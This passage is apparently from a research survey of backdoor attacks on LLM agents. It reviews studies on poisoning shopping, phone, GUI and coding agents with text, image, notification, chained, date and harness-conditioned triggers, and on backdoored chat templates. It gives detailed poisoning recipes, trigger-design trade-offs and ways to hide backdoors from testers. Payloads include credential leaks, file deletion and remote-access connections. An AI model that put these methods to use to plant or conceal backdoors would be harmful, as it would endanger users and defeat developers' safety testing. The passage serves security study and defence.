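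Yang and colleagues had tried dilution on a smaller scale. They kept their 50 poisoned shopping traces and added about 3,800 general conversations, which reduced the poisoned share of the dataset from 2.6% to 0.9%. The trigger in the request still succeeded in 99% of trials. The success rate of the trigger in the search results fell from 78% to 64%, so dilution may have weakened it, although the researchers say the extra data barely affected the attack.

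Chance in training also makes a large difference. In *SilentCall*, four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seed, which controls details such as the order of the data. Their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The final training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss could not have told which runs had produced a working backdoor. The jump between 80 and 100 samples in Boisvert and colleagues' tool experiment could be just as sensitive to the seed.

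The studies also disagree about the number itself:

| Study | Trigger | Poisoned examples | Passes through the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Brand in search results | 50 traces | 3 | 78% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tools | Privacy notice in a customer record | 100 samples | Up to 5 | 97% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | Accessibility passage in a page | 454 steps | Up to 2 | 99% |
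| *SilentCall* | Year in the standing instructions | About 1,000 conversations | 2 | At least 90% in many runs |

Repetition accounts for part of the difference. A model trained five times on 100 poisoned samples gets 500 demonstrations of the payload, while one trained twice on 1,000 conversations gets 2,000. The first two teams updated all of the model's weights. *SilentCall* trained only a small set of added weights, which may learn a new rule more slowly. Its trigger, a year, was also easy to overlook because it takes up only a few digits in a long context, whereas a privacy notice is a whole paragraph. The number of examples that makes a dataset dangerous therefore depends on the training method and the trigger.

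### When poisoned examples outnumber clean ones

More poison doesn't always help the attacker. In *SilentCall*, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger when poisoned examples were no more numerous than clean ones. When they outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 were that precise. The fewer clean examples there were, the worse the problem became:

| Clean examples | Installed backdoors | Median false-trigger rate |
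|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 0.3% |

At the top of the table, the typical agent leaked credentials in nearly every year. Someone would soon notice.

The way the researchers ran the models probably helps explain why the change comes near the point where the two kinds of example are equal. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most likely output. Suppose a model has learned that the extra call is common but hasn't learned that it depends on the year. Its estimate of the chance of the call would then be about

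$$P(\text{extra call}) \approx \frac{N}{N+B}$$

whatever the year is. If $N$ is larger than $B$, this is over one half, and greedy decoding produces the call every time. If $N$ is smaller, it never does. A model of the first kind would pass the 90% test for an installed backdoor without having learned a trigger at all. Some of the installations at high poisoned shares may be of this kind, which would also make the share look more important to learning the trigger than it is.

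The same reasoning makes the 100% poisoning figure in *BadAgent* hard to take literally. Training only on poisoned examples would not teach a model to behave normally without the trigger, yet Wang and colleagues' agents never misfired on clean inputs. Poisoning half the data fits that result better.

An attacker who plants pages for a teacher to read would rarely produce more traces than the rest of the web, so this limit mainly affects people who publish models or supply whole datasets. An imbalance within one type of task could still cause problems. If nearly all the boot-buying traces in a dataset were poisoned, the agent might not learn when to leave a boots listing alone, even if the dataset also had thousands of clean calendar tasks.

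### Common phrases and rare ones

As a trigger, a common phrase is easy for a model to learn and looks innocent in a product description, but it may also appear on pages where the attacker didn't plant it. A rare string is more specific, but it can be harder to learn and a reviewer is more likely to notice it.

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a study of chatbots that are led to write the trigger word in their own answers, used word counts to choose that word. The word "the" appeared in 93–99.5% of the conversations in three large collections, so a backdoor that responded to it would fire almost constantly. The researchers looked for a word that was rare in ordinary conversation but that a model would readily write when the subject called for it. A webpage trigger only needs to be rare, because the attacker writes the page.

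The false-trigger rate doesn't capture this risk. If a stranger's product description happens to contain the attacker's phrase, the full trigger is present and the backdoor is working as designed. Let $q$ be the share of sessions in which the phrase occurs naturally, $s$ the attack success rate and $f$ the false-trigger rate. The share of sessions away from the attacker's page in which the payload appears is then

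$$u = q\,s + (1-q)\,f$$

Suppose a phrase about leather care occurs naturally in 0.5% of shopping sessions, the backdoor succeeds 82% of the time, and the false-trigger rate is 0.1%. A million sessions would then produce about 4,100 leaks from natural occurrences of the phrase and another 1,000 from sessions without it. The planted listing from the earlier example would add only 82. If the phrase almost never occurred naturally, the 4,100 leaks would disappear, but the 1,000 false triggers would remain. A rare trigger is therefore useful to the attacker only if the model has learned not to leak when the trigger is absent.

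Common triggers are also not always easy to learn. When Yang and colleagues widened their triggers to cover more clothing, the attack's success rate with 50 poisoned traces fell from 100% to 68% when the trigger was in the request, and from 78% to 61% when it was in the search results. They think this happened because the clean data contained similar requests in which the agent bought other brands, which counteracted the poisoned traces.

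Combining common words is one way around the trade-off. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built triggers from one to five ordinary terms in a subject such as livestreaming or medicine. The backdoor was meant to fire only if the request contained all the terms, in any order. They report that longer combinations fire by accident less often. If two unrelated words each appear in 1% of requests, about 0.01% would contain both, but words from one subject tend to occur together, so the real gain is smaller. They used 2,500 poisoned examples for each trigger, along with matched clean ones, and put the trigger in the user's request. They didn't test whether an agent would learn such a combination as easily from words scattered across a webpage.

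A whole sentence can also serve as a rare trigger, because the exact sentence may appear nowhere else even if its words are familiar. The accessibility passage used by Boisvert and colleagues was easy for the model to learn and unremarkable to read. The model might have learned to respond to those particular words or to any text about accessibility. In the second case, a trigger that seems rare would behave like a common one. The experiment doesn't show which the model learned, because the researchers report no false-trigger rates.

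Some evidence suggests that models also respond to text related to the trigger. Yang and colleagues tested agents trained to buy a favoured brand when the user's request contained a trigger word. In 200 shopping tasks without that word, the agents bought the brand only once or twice, each time when the request was for another kind of shoe. The false-trigger rate was at most 1% overall, but it must have been higher among shoe requests.

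## Can an image or a sequence of events serve as a trigger?

Both images and sequences of events can serve as triggers. Researchers have built backdoors that respond to a patch of visual noise, the icon in a phone notification, or a series of cues on successive pages. The image triggers work on agents that read screenshots, and one of them targets how the agent finds the right place to click, a step that text-based agents don't need.

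### From a plan to a point on the screen

An agent that reads the accessibility tree can click a button by naming its entry in the tree, but an agent that sees only a screenshot has to give the button's position. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) shows a typical set-up for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, in which the model gives horizontal and vertical coordinates between 0 and 999. The harness moves the pointer to that position and clicks. A button halfway across the screen has a horizontal coordinate of about 500, regardless of the screen's width in pixels.

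Researchers call this matching of words to positions grounding. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, describe two ways to build it into an agent. In the first, a planning model reads the request and the screenshot $I$, then writes a description $D$ of what to click, such as "the Add to basket button". A separate grounding model $V_g$ turns the description into coordinates:

$$C = V_g(I, D)$$

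In the second, one model does both jobs. Its developers first teach it grounding from a large collection of screenshots, descriptions and correct coordinates, then train it on whole tasks.

In both designs, grounding has its own training data, which an attacker can poison without knowing what tasks the agent will do. The agent can then click the wrong element even when its plan is correct. A reviewer who read only the plan would see a sensible decision to add the boots to the basket, even if the agent had clicked an advertisement.

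### A patch of noise that attracts clicks

Ye and colleagues poisoned a tenth of their grounding examples, or 6,551 of about 65,500. In each one, they pasted a patch of random noise, 20 pixels square, somewhere on the screenshot and replaced the correct coordinates with the patch's position. They left the descriptions unchanged. The model learned this rule:

$$V_g(I,D)=\begin{cases}\text{position of the patch} & \text{if } I \text{ contains the patch}\\ \text{position of whatever } D \text{ describes} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

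This makes the payload more flexible than a fixed tool call. The agent learns in training to click the patch, but the attacker decides later where to put it. A dishonest seller could add it to a product photo so that agents open that listing instead of a better one. Putting it on a button is harder, because that usually requires control of the site. In the researchers' example, an agent looking for a laptop would have ignored a cookie notice, but it clicked "Accept All" once the patch was on that button.

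The researchers tested two sizes of Qwen2-VL, first on grounding alone and then as part of complete agents:

| Test | Success, 2 billion parameters | Success, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding alone | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| After clean training on phone tasks | 73–75% | 86–91% |
| After clean training on web tasks | 91–94% | 97–98% |
| With GPT-4o as planner, web | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| With GPT-4o as planner, desktop | 39.0% | 41.6% |

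Unpoisoned models clicked the patch's position by chance in at most 9% of trials. The backdoor barely changed accuracy on clean screenshots, which was 71.6% for the smaller poisoned model and 71.0% for its clean counterpart. The attack's success rate varied more between model families, at 95% on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B but about 60% on LLaVA-NeXT, which was also poor at finding ordinary buttons.

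The second and third rows show that the backdoor survived clean training on the agent's actual tasks. That training used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that updating all the weights might erase the backdoor. Survival also depended on which part of the model they poisoned. In the smaller model, the backdoor's success rate on phone tasks fell to 9–17% when they poisoned only the part that processes language, but stayed at about 75% when they poisoned only the part that processes images. Extra training on clean grounding examples, up to half as many as in the original training, also had little effect on a backdoor in the image-processing part.

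The researchers describe their faintest patches as invisible to the human eye. Making the noise fainter hardly reduced success when the image-processing part of the model carried the backdoor. Changes in resolution matter more, because the model shrinks large screenshots before reading them, which distorts the patch. This may explain the weak desktop results. The attack still worked when images were scaled to between half and double their original size. Many websites also compress the pictures that sellers upload, but the experiments didn't vary compression.

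Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, reproduced the basic effect with a more visible cue. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to click a patch wherever it appeared, and it did so in 908 of 1,000 triggered steps. An image trigger doesn't have to be a distinct object in one place. They trained another agent to respond to an icon repeated faintly across the whole screen, and it took the attacker's action in 981 of 1,000 triggered steps.

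### Phone notifications and the timing of an attack

A phone notification lets the attacker choose when the trigger appears, whereas a patch in a product photo has no effect until an agent opens the page. The attacker sends the victim a message or friend request through an ordinary app, the phone displays a notification over whatever is on the screen, and the agent's next screenshot includes it. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRAE* that data breaches have already exposed many people's phone numbers and email addresses, so finding where to send the message isn't hard.

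The trigger is the app's icon, and the words in the message don't matter. Luo and colleagues linked as many as ten popular apps to different actions, such as returning to the home screen, typing a fixed text or declaring the task finished. The attacker could in principle make the agent perform a sequence of actions by sending notifications from several apps in turn.

Phone agents typically take a screenshot every two to three seconds, and notifications stay on the screen for two to five seconds. A notification that lasts three seconds or more would nearly always appear in a screenshot. One that lasts two seconds would appear about two thirds of the time if the agent took a screenshot every three seconds. But the attacker can't see the phone, so the agent may not be running when the notification arrives, and a click at coordinates fixed during training may land on something unexpected.

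Icons are harder to learn than the patch because they are tiny and the notifications otherwise look alike. Luo and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages. The first made its internal representations of screens with the same icon more similar, and those of screens with different icons less similar. The second taught it to link each icon to its action. This stage also included ordinary screens and harmless notifications from other apps, so that the model wouldn't respond to every notification.

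The experiments covered four phone agents, all built on Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model. Tasks such as shopping, installing apps and moving between apps came from two collections of recorded phone sessions, GUIOdyssey and AITW. With three icons, the attack success rate averaged 90–96%, depending on the agent. Simple poisoning without the special training method reached 37–82%. Notifications that contained written instructions worked only 1–3% of the time, so the agents were responding to what they had learned and not just to an interruption. On one agent, 2,000 poisoned examples per icon were enough for a success rate over 91%.

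When the researchers linked an icon to every action an agent supported, success was still 85–99.6%. However, the agents also performed one of the attacker's actions after 11–25% of harmless notifications. Luo and colleagues call this rate low, but it would be a serious problem for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden. If an agent saw five harmless notifications while working, and each had an independent 11% chance of setting it off, the chance of at least one misfire would be

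$$1-(1-0.11)^5 \approx 44\%$$

At 25%, it would be about 76%. The attacker would choose when the deliberate attacks happen, but the victim's other apps would cause many accidental ones.

These experiments used recorded screens and scored each action separately, partly because the agents were too unreliable for long live sessions. Even before poisoning, no agent completed more than 12% of tasks from start to finish. The results show that a notification can redirect a single action, but a planned series of notifications on a working phone remains untested.

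### Cues that have to arrive in order

The backdoor in *Chain-of-Trigger* is meant to control several actions in a row without responding to a stray cue. Qiu and colleagues trained shopping agents to continue the attack at step $k$ only if

$$t_k \text{ is in the current observation and } t_1,\ldots,t_{k-1} \text{ have already appeared in order}$$

where $t_1$ is in the user's request and the later cues are on pages. The payload was to buy the most expensive product in WebShop, a simulated shop. To choose the later cues, the researchers worked out how to reach that product and picked distinctive words from the pages along the way. Those words were already part of the shop, so the attacker didn't have to plant them.

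Suppose that a user wants hiking boots for under €120, and the attacker wants the agent to buy a €900 pair. Cue A is an odd token in the request, cue B is the name of the expensive product line, and cue C is a phrase from its product page. In all three cases below, the request contains A:

| Page | Full chain | Missing cue | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | The agent searches for the €900 boots | The agent searches for the €900 boots | The agent searches for the €900 boots |
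| Results page | B is there, so the agent opens their listing | B isn't there, so the agent breaks off | C appears before B, so the agent breaks off |
| Product page | C is there, so the agent buys them | The agent opens a pair under €120 and orders it | The agent opens a pair under €120 and orders it |

Breaking off is itself a learned action. Qiu and colleagues call it a rollback, and their correction rate is the share of trials with a broken chain in which the agent rolls back. They tested four text-based agents on 393 trajectories, or sequences of shopping steps. These are averages over the steps:

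| Model | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 0% | 100% |

Each success rate is for a single step, so the chance of completing the whole chain is somewhat lower. Llama's rates for the three steps were 99%, 98% and 95%. If each rate is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the full attack would work about 92% of the time.

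An agent can also avoid the malicious action without rolling back. When the second cue was missing but the first and third were present, Llama never took the malicious action, but it rolled back in only 57% of trials. False-trigger rates weren't always low, either. In a variant that targeted products within a price range, AgentLM took the malicious action in 20% of trials where the first two cues were present but the third was missing.

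The tests are stronger evidence that the agent needs all three cues than that it checks their order. They covered each cue alone and each pair, but not all three cues in the wrong order. On a shopping site, the results page normally comes before the product page, so an agent could pass these tests by learning which words to expect at each step.

The first cue can also be a common word, which users might type themselves. When a common adverb replaced the rare token, AgentLM followed the full chain every time and never misfired on a partial one. Qiu and colleagues also trained an agent that saw images of the shop. It usually followed the chain, although its success rate at the third step is 100% in one of their tables and 75% in another.

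### Why training on broken chains made some agents better shoppers

About 70% of the training examples showed normal shopping, 20% taught the attack and 9% contained broken chains. In the broken-chain examples, the agent reached a page that didn't fit what had come before, and the correct response was to roll back. Rolling back is also useful when a shop returns an error or the wrong page.

Qiu and colleagues tested this in an ordinary shop, in one whose first response was blank, and in one that replaced each page with an unrelated page 30% of the time. They compared the backdoored agents with agents trained only on successful shopping sessions:

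| Task success rate, clean training / backdoored | Ordinary shop | Blank first response | Random wrong pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 56% / 68% | 59% / 61% | 39% / 47% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 78% / 80% | 55% / 78% | 55% / 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 4% / 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% / 10% | 22% / 10% | 8% / 7% |

Only AgentLM and AgentEvol, which had already learned to use WebShop before this experiment, benefited. AgentEvol's improvement after a blank response is the clearest sign of better recovery. AgentLM improved mainly in the ordinary shop. Among 200 tasks there, its backdoored version completed 28 that the clean version failed, while the reverse happened on only 4.

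The results with random wrong pages are weaker than they look. In sessions where a wrong page appeared, backdoored AgentLM completed 1.8% of tasks and backdoored AgentEvol 8.8%, while the cleanly trained versions completed none. Most of AgentLM's gain came from sessions without a wrong page.

The experiment shows that a backdoored agent can score higher than a clean one, so a good score is no evidence that a downloaded model is safe. It doesn't show that a backdoor itself makes agents more robust, because the poisoned training data had about 1,200 examples of recovering from an unexpected page and the clean data had none. A developer could write similar examples without any triggers and might get the same benefit.

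### Conditions that nobody has to plant

Some triggers are facts about the world that a model reads during normal work, like the year in *SilentCall*. A date trigger affects every copy of the model at once, because it starts appearing in nearly all sessions on the chosen day. Tests before that day won't reveal the backdoor unless the tester sets the clock far enough forward. After that day, the agent misbehaves so often that somebody will probably notice, unless a second condition limits the attack to particular users or tasks.

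Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Ghost Hand*, built phone agents with backdoors that activated only when the user made a certain type of request, such as changing a setting, and the session had reached a certain state. The state could be defined by a particular earlier action, something on the screen or how far the task had progressed. The agent then made one extra tool call in the background and carried on with the user's task. On two collections of phone tasks, these backdoors succeeded in at least 99.7% of triggered trials.

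The double condition also hid the backdoor better than a simple condition did. On one dataset, the clean agent chose exactly the right action 75.8% of the time. A backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence reduced this to 61.1%, while the agent with the double condition scored 76.4%. Cheng and colleagues trained their own backdoor with a more elaborate method, but most of the advantage remained when they left out the method's main addition, so the conditions themselves seem to matter.

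Matsuoka lists other possible conditions, including a user's location or organisation, the political context, the names of connected tools and the permissions the agent has. Researchers haven't demonstrated all of them. A condition based on permissions would be particularly hard to test for. If a model misbehaves only when it can send email, someone testing it in a chat window without tools could ask any number of questions and never meet the condition. Matsuoka therefore argues that a chat test can't certify the same model for use in a different harness.

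### What each attacker has to control

The attacker's work after deployment ranges from placing a picture to doing nothing at all, and the control needed beforehand varies just as much:

| Study | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Some of the grounding data | Put the patch where the agent will see it |
| Luo and colleagues | The model's later training and a way to distribute it | Send a notification while the agent is working |
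| Qiu and colleagues | All of the training data and the training process | Get the first cue into the request; the shop's own pages supply the rest |
| Cheng and colleagues | The training data and the training process | Nothing; ordinary requests and phone states supply the trigger |
| *SilentCall* | Poisoned examples in the agent's training data | Nothing; the date arrives by itself |

The first row has the weakest assumption about training, because Ye and colleagues' attacker only supplies data and doesn't touch the model. That attacker can still change the coordinates in thousands of examples, which a seller who edits a listing can't do. Part of the grounding data came from pages in Common Crawl, but the researchers altered the examples themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that the owner of a crawled page could plant the same rule.

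*Chain-of-Trigger* assumes a much more powerful attacker, a company that trains and supplies the shopping agent and so can write every training example and set their proportions. The company can also explore the target shop in advance to find suitable cues. A seller who can edit one page could supply a cue for a later step, but couldn't train the agent to act on it.

An attacker who poisoned a teacher's pages would be somewhere in between. The rest of the web would supply plenty of normal sessions, but these would rarely include traces in which only some of the cues appear and the agent rolls back. The attacker would still need such traces, because without them the student might learn to respond to one cue alone, and the attack would lose the precision that the chain was meant to provide.

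## When does a learned trigger fire in a deployed agent?

A learned trigger does harm only if four things happen in order. The agent has to open the page or file that contains the cue, and the harness has to pass the cue on. The model then has to recognise it, often in surroundings unlike any it met in training, and produce the payload. Finally, the harness has to offer the action that the payload needs and have permission to execute it. The chance of harm in one session is the product of the four:

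$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{visit}) \times P(\text{passed on}\mid\text{visit}) \times P(\text{payload}\mid\text{passed on}) \times P(\text{executed}\mid\text{payload})$$

Suppose 100 sessions open the planted boots listing, and 10 of the agents work from screenshots and never scroll down to the cue. If the backdoor works on 82% of the agents that see the cue, about 74 of the other 90 try to leak the address. If only half of those can send messages without asking the user, about 37 addresses leak. The published attack success rate would still be 82%, because it usually measures only how often agents attempt the leak after seeing the cue.

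Some cues meet the first condition on their own. The company file paths that Hu and colleagues used would appear during ordinary work on that company's computers. The fourth condition depends on whoever sets up the agent. Matsuoka points out that a leak requires access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a way to send data out and a recipient, and that removing any one of these prevents it. Some harnesses give the model a command line with few limits. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has a sandbox that would confine the damage, but Matsuoka notes that it is off by default.

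### Teaching a coding agent to obey a keyword

The third condition is the hardest to judge from most experiments, because they test the agent on the same kind of task it trained on. In *Kerkoporta*, by contrast, Syros and colleagues backdoored two coding agents and tested them on software projects unrelated to the training data.

Their attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a useful coding assistant and has no further control over it. The researchers used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. A larger Qwen model acted as the teacher. It worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and supplied about 2,400 sessions in which it had solved the task. The trigger was a made-up keyword, and each agent learned one of three payloads:

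- deleting the files it was working on, which ends the task
- installing a hook that sends the attacker every command later typed on the computer
- opening a connection through which the attacker can control the computer

To make a poisoned session, the researchers inserted the keyword into one tool result and rewrote the agent's next turn. In the rewritten turn, the agent noted the keyword in its reasoning, said it would carry out the payload, and made the call. In the following turn, it noted that the call was done. For the second and third payloads, it then finished the user's task as before. The student learned only from the turns after the keyword appeared.

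Each poisoned session had a clean twin with the same history but no keyword, in which the agent simply carried on. Without such twins, a student might learn that tool results in general call for the payload. The twins also affect how to read the poison rates. Syros and colleagues count poisoned sessions relative to the clean sessions they started with. If that rate is $\rho$, the poisoned share of the final training data is

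$$\frac{\rho}{1+2\rho}$$

so a rate of 25% means about 600 poisoned sessions, or 17% of the data, and a rate of 50% means about 1,200, or 25%.

### Familiar tasks and unseen repositories

For the familiar tests, the researchers used coding tasks they had held back from the same collection as the training data. For the unseen tests, they gave the agent a harmless job in each of five public code repositories, such as summarising the project. They hid the keyword in a filename or inside a file that the job would lead the agent to read. The agent did each job 20 times with the keyword and 20 times without it.

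At poison rates up to 10%, or about 240 poisoned sessions, neither agent ever carried out the payload in an unseen repository. The researchers tested these lower rates only with the command-copying hook. At the higher rates, they tested all three payloads:

| Parameters | Payload | Familiar, 25% rate | Unseen, 25% rate | Familiar, 50% rate | Unseen, 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Delete files | 95% | 63% | 95% | 84% |
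| 4 billion | Copy commands | 92% | 33% | 86% | 95% |
| 4 billion | Open connection | 86% | 44% | 94% | 90% |
| 9 billion | Delete files | 100% | 49% | 100% | 94% |
| 9 billion | Copy commands | 95% | 58% | 94% | 84% |
| 9 billion | Open connection | 97% | 58% | 95% | 89% |

Testing only familiar tasks would have suggested that 600 poisoned sessions were plenty. The improvement from 25% to 50% in unseen repositories appears in all six rows, so it is unlikely to be chance. The differences between payloads and model sizes are less reliable, since *SilentCall* showed that the random seed alone can decide whether a backdoor works. Both the number of poisoned sessions and their share of the data rose between the two rates, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

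The averages also conceal very uneven behaviour. These are the results for the file-deleting payload at the 25% rate:

| Job in the unseen repository | Where the keyword was | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the files and explain the main ones | Filename | 50% | 20% |
| Summarise the README and main source file | File content | 100% | 100% |
| Find marked comments and carry them out | File content | 95% | 100% |
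| Describe how the tests are organised | Filename | 72% | 16% |
| Report the project's version and purpose | File content | 0% | 10% |

In the second and last jobs, the agent used the same reading tool to open a file containing the keyword, yet the smaller agent deleted everything in one repository and nothing in the other. The difference therefore comes from something about the job or the surrounding text other than the keyword's location. An attacker who publishes a model can't know which projects its users will open.

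The experiment's jobs were chosen to lead the agent to the keyword, so the results don't show how often an agent would come across one on its own. Even so, the keyword appeared in only 90 to 99 of every 100 runs, and most of the misses occurred when the agent described the tests without listing the file whose name contained the keyword. The success rates exclude runs where the keyword didn't appear. For the smaller agent with the command-copying hook at the 50% rate, the table gives 95%, but the keyword appeared in 90 of 100 runs and the attack worked in 85.

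An agent can also attempt the payload and fail to carry it out. With the same hook at the 25% rate, the smaller agent attempted the payload in 41% of the runs where it saw the keyword but succeeded in 33%, because it sometimes miscopied the command. In every other case in the table, the payload worked whenever the agent attempted it. Syros and colleagues left human approval out of the experiment, so these figures describe agents that run commands without asking. A user who had to confirm each command might notice an unexplained deletion.

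Eleven of the twelve backdoors never produced the payload in clean runs, where the keyword was absent. The exception was the larger agent with the connection payload, which produced it in 5 of 100 clean runs. All 5 were among the 20 runs in one repository. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and in the boots example a rate of 1% was enough to expose the attack. The researchers didn't test near misses, such as a keyword with one character changed.

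### What happens without reasoning about the cue

Modern agents usually write out some reasoning before they act, and the poisoned sessions included reasoning about the keyword. Syros and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing it and leaving the payload in place. They used the command-copying hook at the 50% rate:

| Poisoned sessions | Test | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
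|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning about the keyword | Familiar | 86% | 94% |
| With reasoning about the keyword | Unseen | 95% | 84% |
| Without it | Familiar | 2% | 61% |
| Without it | Unseen | 1% | 0% |

Without the reasoning, the larger agent still learned something, but it worked only on familiar tasks. The agent may have picked up on features other than the keyword that the poisoned sessions shared. When the reasoning names the keyword, the agent has an explicit intermediate step to reproduce, which can be the same in any repository. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't examine the models' internals to confirm it. They think larger models may not need the reasoning to acknowledge the keyword.

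The paper also presents these results as a comparison with *BadAgent*, the 2024 attack by Wang and colleagues, and reports that the older method reaches only 1% and 0% on unseen repositories. These figures match the table because "the older method" here means the new one without the reasoning. The comparison shows that the 2024 method transfers badly to reasoning models, but it gives no reason to doubt the original results, which came from models that didn't reason in this way.

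### The same model in another harness

A user who downloads a backdoored model may run it in a harness that the attacker didn't train for. Syros and colleagues put agents that had trained on Claude Code sessions into two others, the open-source Pi and OpenAI's Codex CLI, without any further training:

| Parameters | Claude Code | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 9 billion | 91% | 77% | 63% |

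The researchers attribute the weaker results in Codex to its tools. Claude Code and Pi both have a simple tool for running commands, while in Codex the agent had to wrap the command in a second one. This probably explains part of the difference. But in the job about the project's version, the smaller agent's success rate fell from 100% in Claude Code to zero in both Codex and Pi, even though Pi's tool closely resembles the one the agent had learned. Other parts of the context, such as the harness's standing instructions, may also matter.

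An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness on purpose. The researchers trained agents to carry out the payload only if the keyword appeared and the harness offered a scheduling tool, chosen because only Claude Code had it. The training data included sessions with only the keyword and sessions with only the tool, and in both the agent behaved normally. With both present, the attack succeeded in 63% of trials for the smaller agent and 95% for the larger. The attack never succeeded when the researchers removed the tool or moved the agent to Pi. A tester using a simplified harness could therefore show the model the correct keyword and see nothing wrong.

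To keep the tests light, the researchers cut Claude Code's roughly 40 tools down to a few. They don't report how well the backdoors work with the full set, whose descriptions take up much more of the context.

Other researchers have made the agent's situation part of the trigger. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes 7-billion-parameter models that almost always wrote vulnerable code when text before a short programming problem described them as working alongside other agents. The researchers leave open whether the models would respond to live signs of other agents, such as files changing while they work.

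### Why this attack needed so many examples

Boisvert and colleagues reached 97% on their shop tasks with 100 poisoned samples, while Syros and colleagues saw no effect in unseen repositories with 240 poisoned sessions. No experiment has varied the differences between the two studies one at a time, so any explanation for the different results is an interpretation.

The choice of test accounts for some of the gap. Boisvert and colleagues tested their agents in the same shop where they had trained them, and the coding agents also did far better on familiar tasks. But the choice of test doesn't explain the whole gap, because at poison rates of 10% or less the coding agents sometimes failed on familiar tasks too.

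The training method probably helped raise the number of poisoned examples needed. Syros and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Boisvert and colleagues updated the whole model. *SilentCall*, which also trained only added weights, needed about 1,000 poisoned examples even on familiar requests, close to the numbers here. The clean twins may also raise the number, since the agent has to learn when not to act as well as when to act.

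The trigger and the type of model may also matter. A made-up keyword resembles the random-looking strings that Boisvert and colleagues found much harder to teach than a meaningful passage. The Qwen3.5 models had already been trained extensively to reason about coding tasks, and a few hundred sessions may not be enough to add a new behavior.

An attacker who publishes a model can make a quarter of its fine-tuning data malicious, which would be hard for an attacker who plants pages for a teacher model to read. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned at most 5% of the data in their environment-poisoning experiments and tested the student models on familiar tasks. Nobody has shown that a backdoor planted this way would work on unfamiliar websites.

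### Does a cue still matter several steps later?

Because the context only grows, a cue could affect the agent long after the step at which it arrived. To measure this, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, divided an agent's work into planning, retrieving memories and using tools, and interfered with one stage at a time. They ran seven published attacks on agents that answered questions, wrote code, drove a simulated car or used the web.

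For GPT models, the abstract puts the rate of trigger persistence at 43.58% when the attack targeted planning, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tools. Those are the same numbers that a later table gives as average attack success rates:

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
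| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

These success rates measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, not how long a cue kept having an effect. An attack that succeeded at the step where the cue arrived would count the same as one that succeeded ten steps later. The high rates for memory are consistent with a lasting effect, since a poisoned memory can return to the context repeatedly, but the study doesn't rule out other explanations.

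The averages also leave out the web agents, which had very different results. On web tasks, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's aim in at most 9% of trials under any attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 97% of trials under the planning attack and in none under the other attacks.

Driving tasks give the best hint that an attack's effects build up from one step to the next. The planning attack BadChain succeeded in over 90% of driving trials on every open model, compared with 12–22% of question-answering and coding trials. Feng and colleagues argue that small errors compound because each wrong move changes the situation in which the agent makes its next decision. That is plausible, but making a car brake suddenly may also be an easier goal than making a program delete a database.

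The framework adds most of these attacks to a component around the model rather than training a backdoor into its weights, so the researchers could test GPT and Claude without retraining them. The study is therefore better evidence about poisoned memories and tool outputs than about learned triggers. In *Kerkoporta*, the training examples always placed the payload immediately after the keyword, so that experiment doesn't show whether a learned trigger can act after a delay either.

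### When the chat template carries the rule

An attacker can avoid the difficulty of teaching a model to recognise a cue by putting the rule in a file that comes with it. Open models usually come with a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. It runs every time the model produces a reply. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added a condition to this program. If $T$ is the original template, $m$ the conversation, $\tau$ the trigger and $\pi$ a hidden instruction, the altered template is

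$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\pi \text{ followed by } T(m) & \text{if the newest message contains } \tau\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A backdoored template leaves the model's weights unchanged. Unlike a learned backdoor, it has code that checks for the trigger, so the check works equally well in any repository or shop. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly what the original template would have given it. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of attack, also without retraining.

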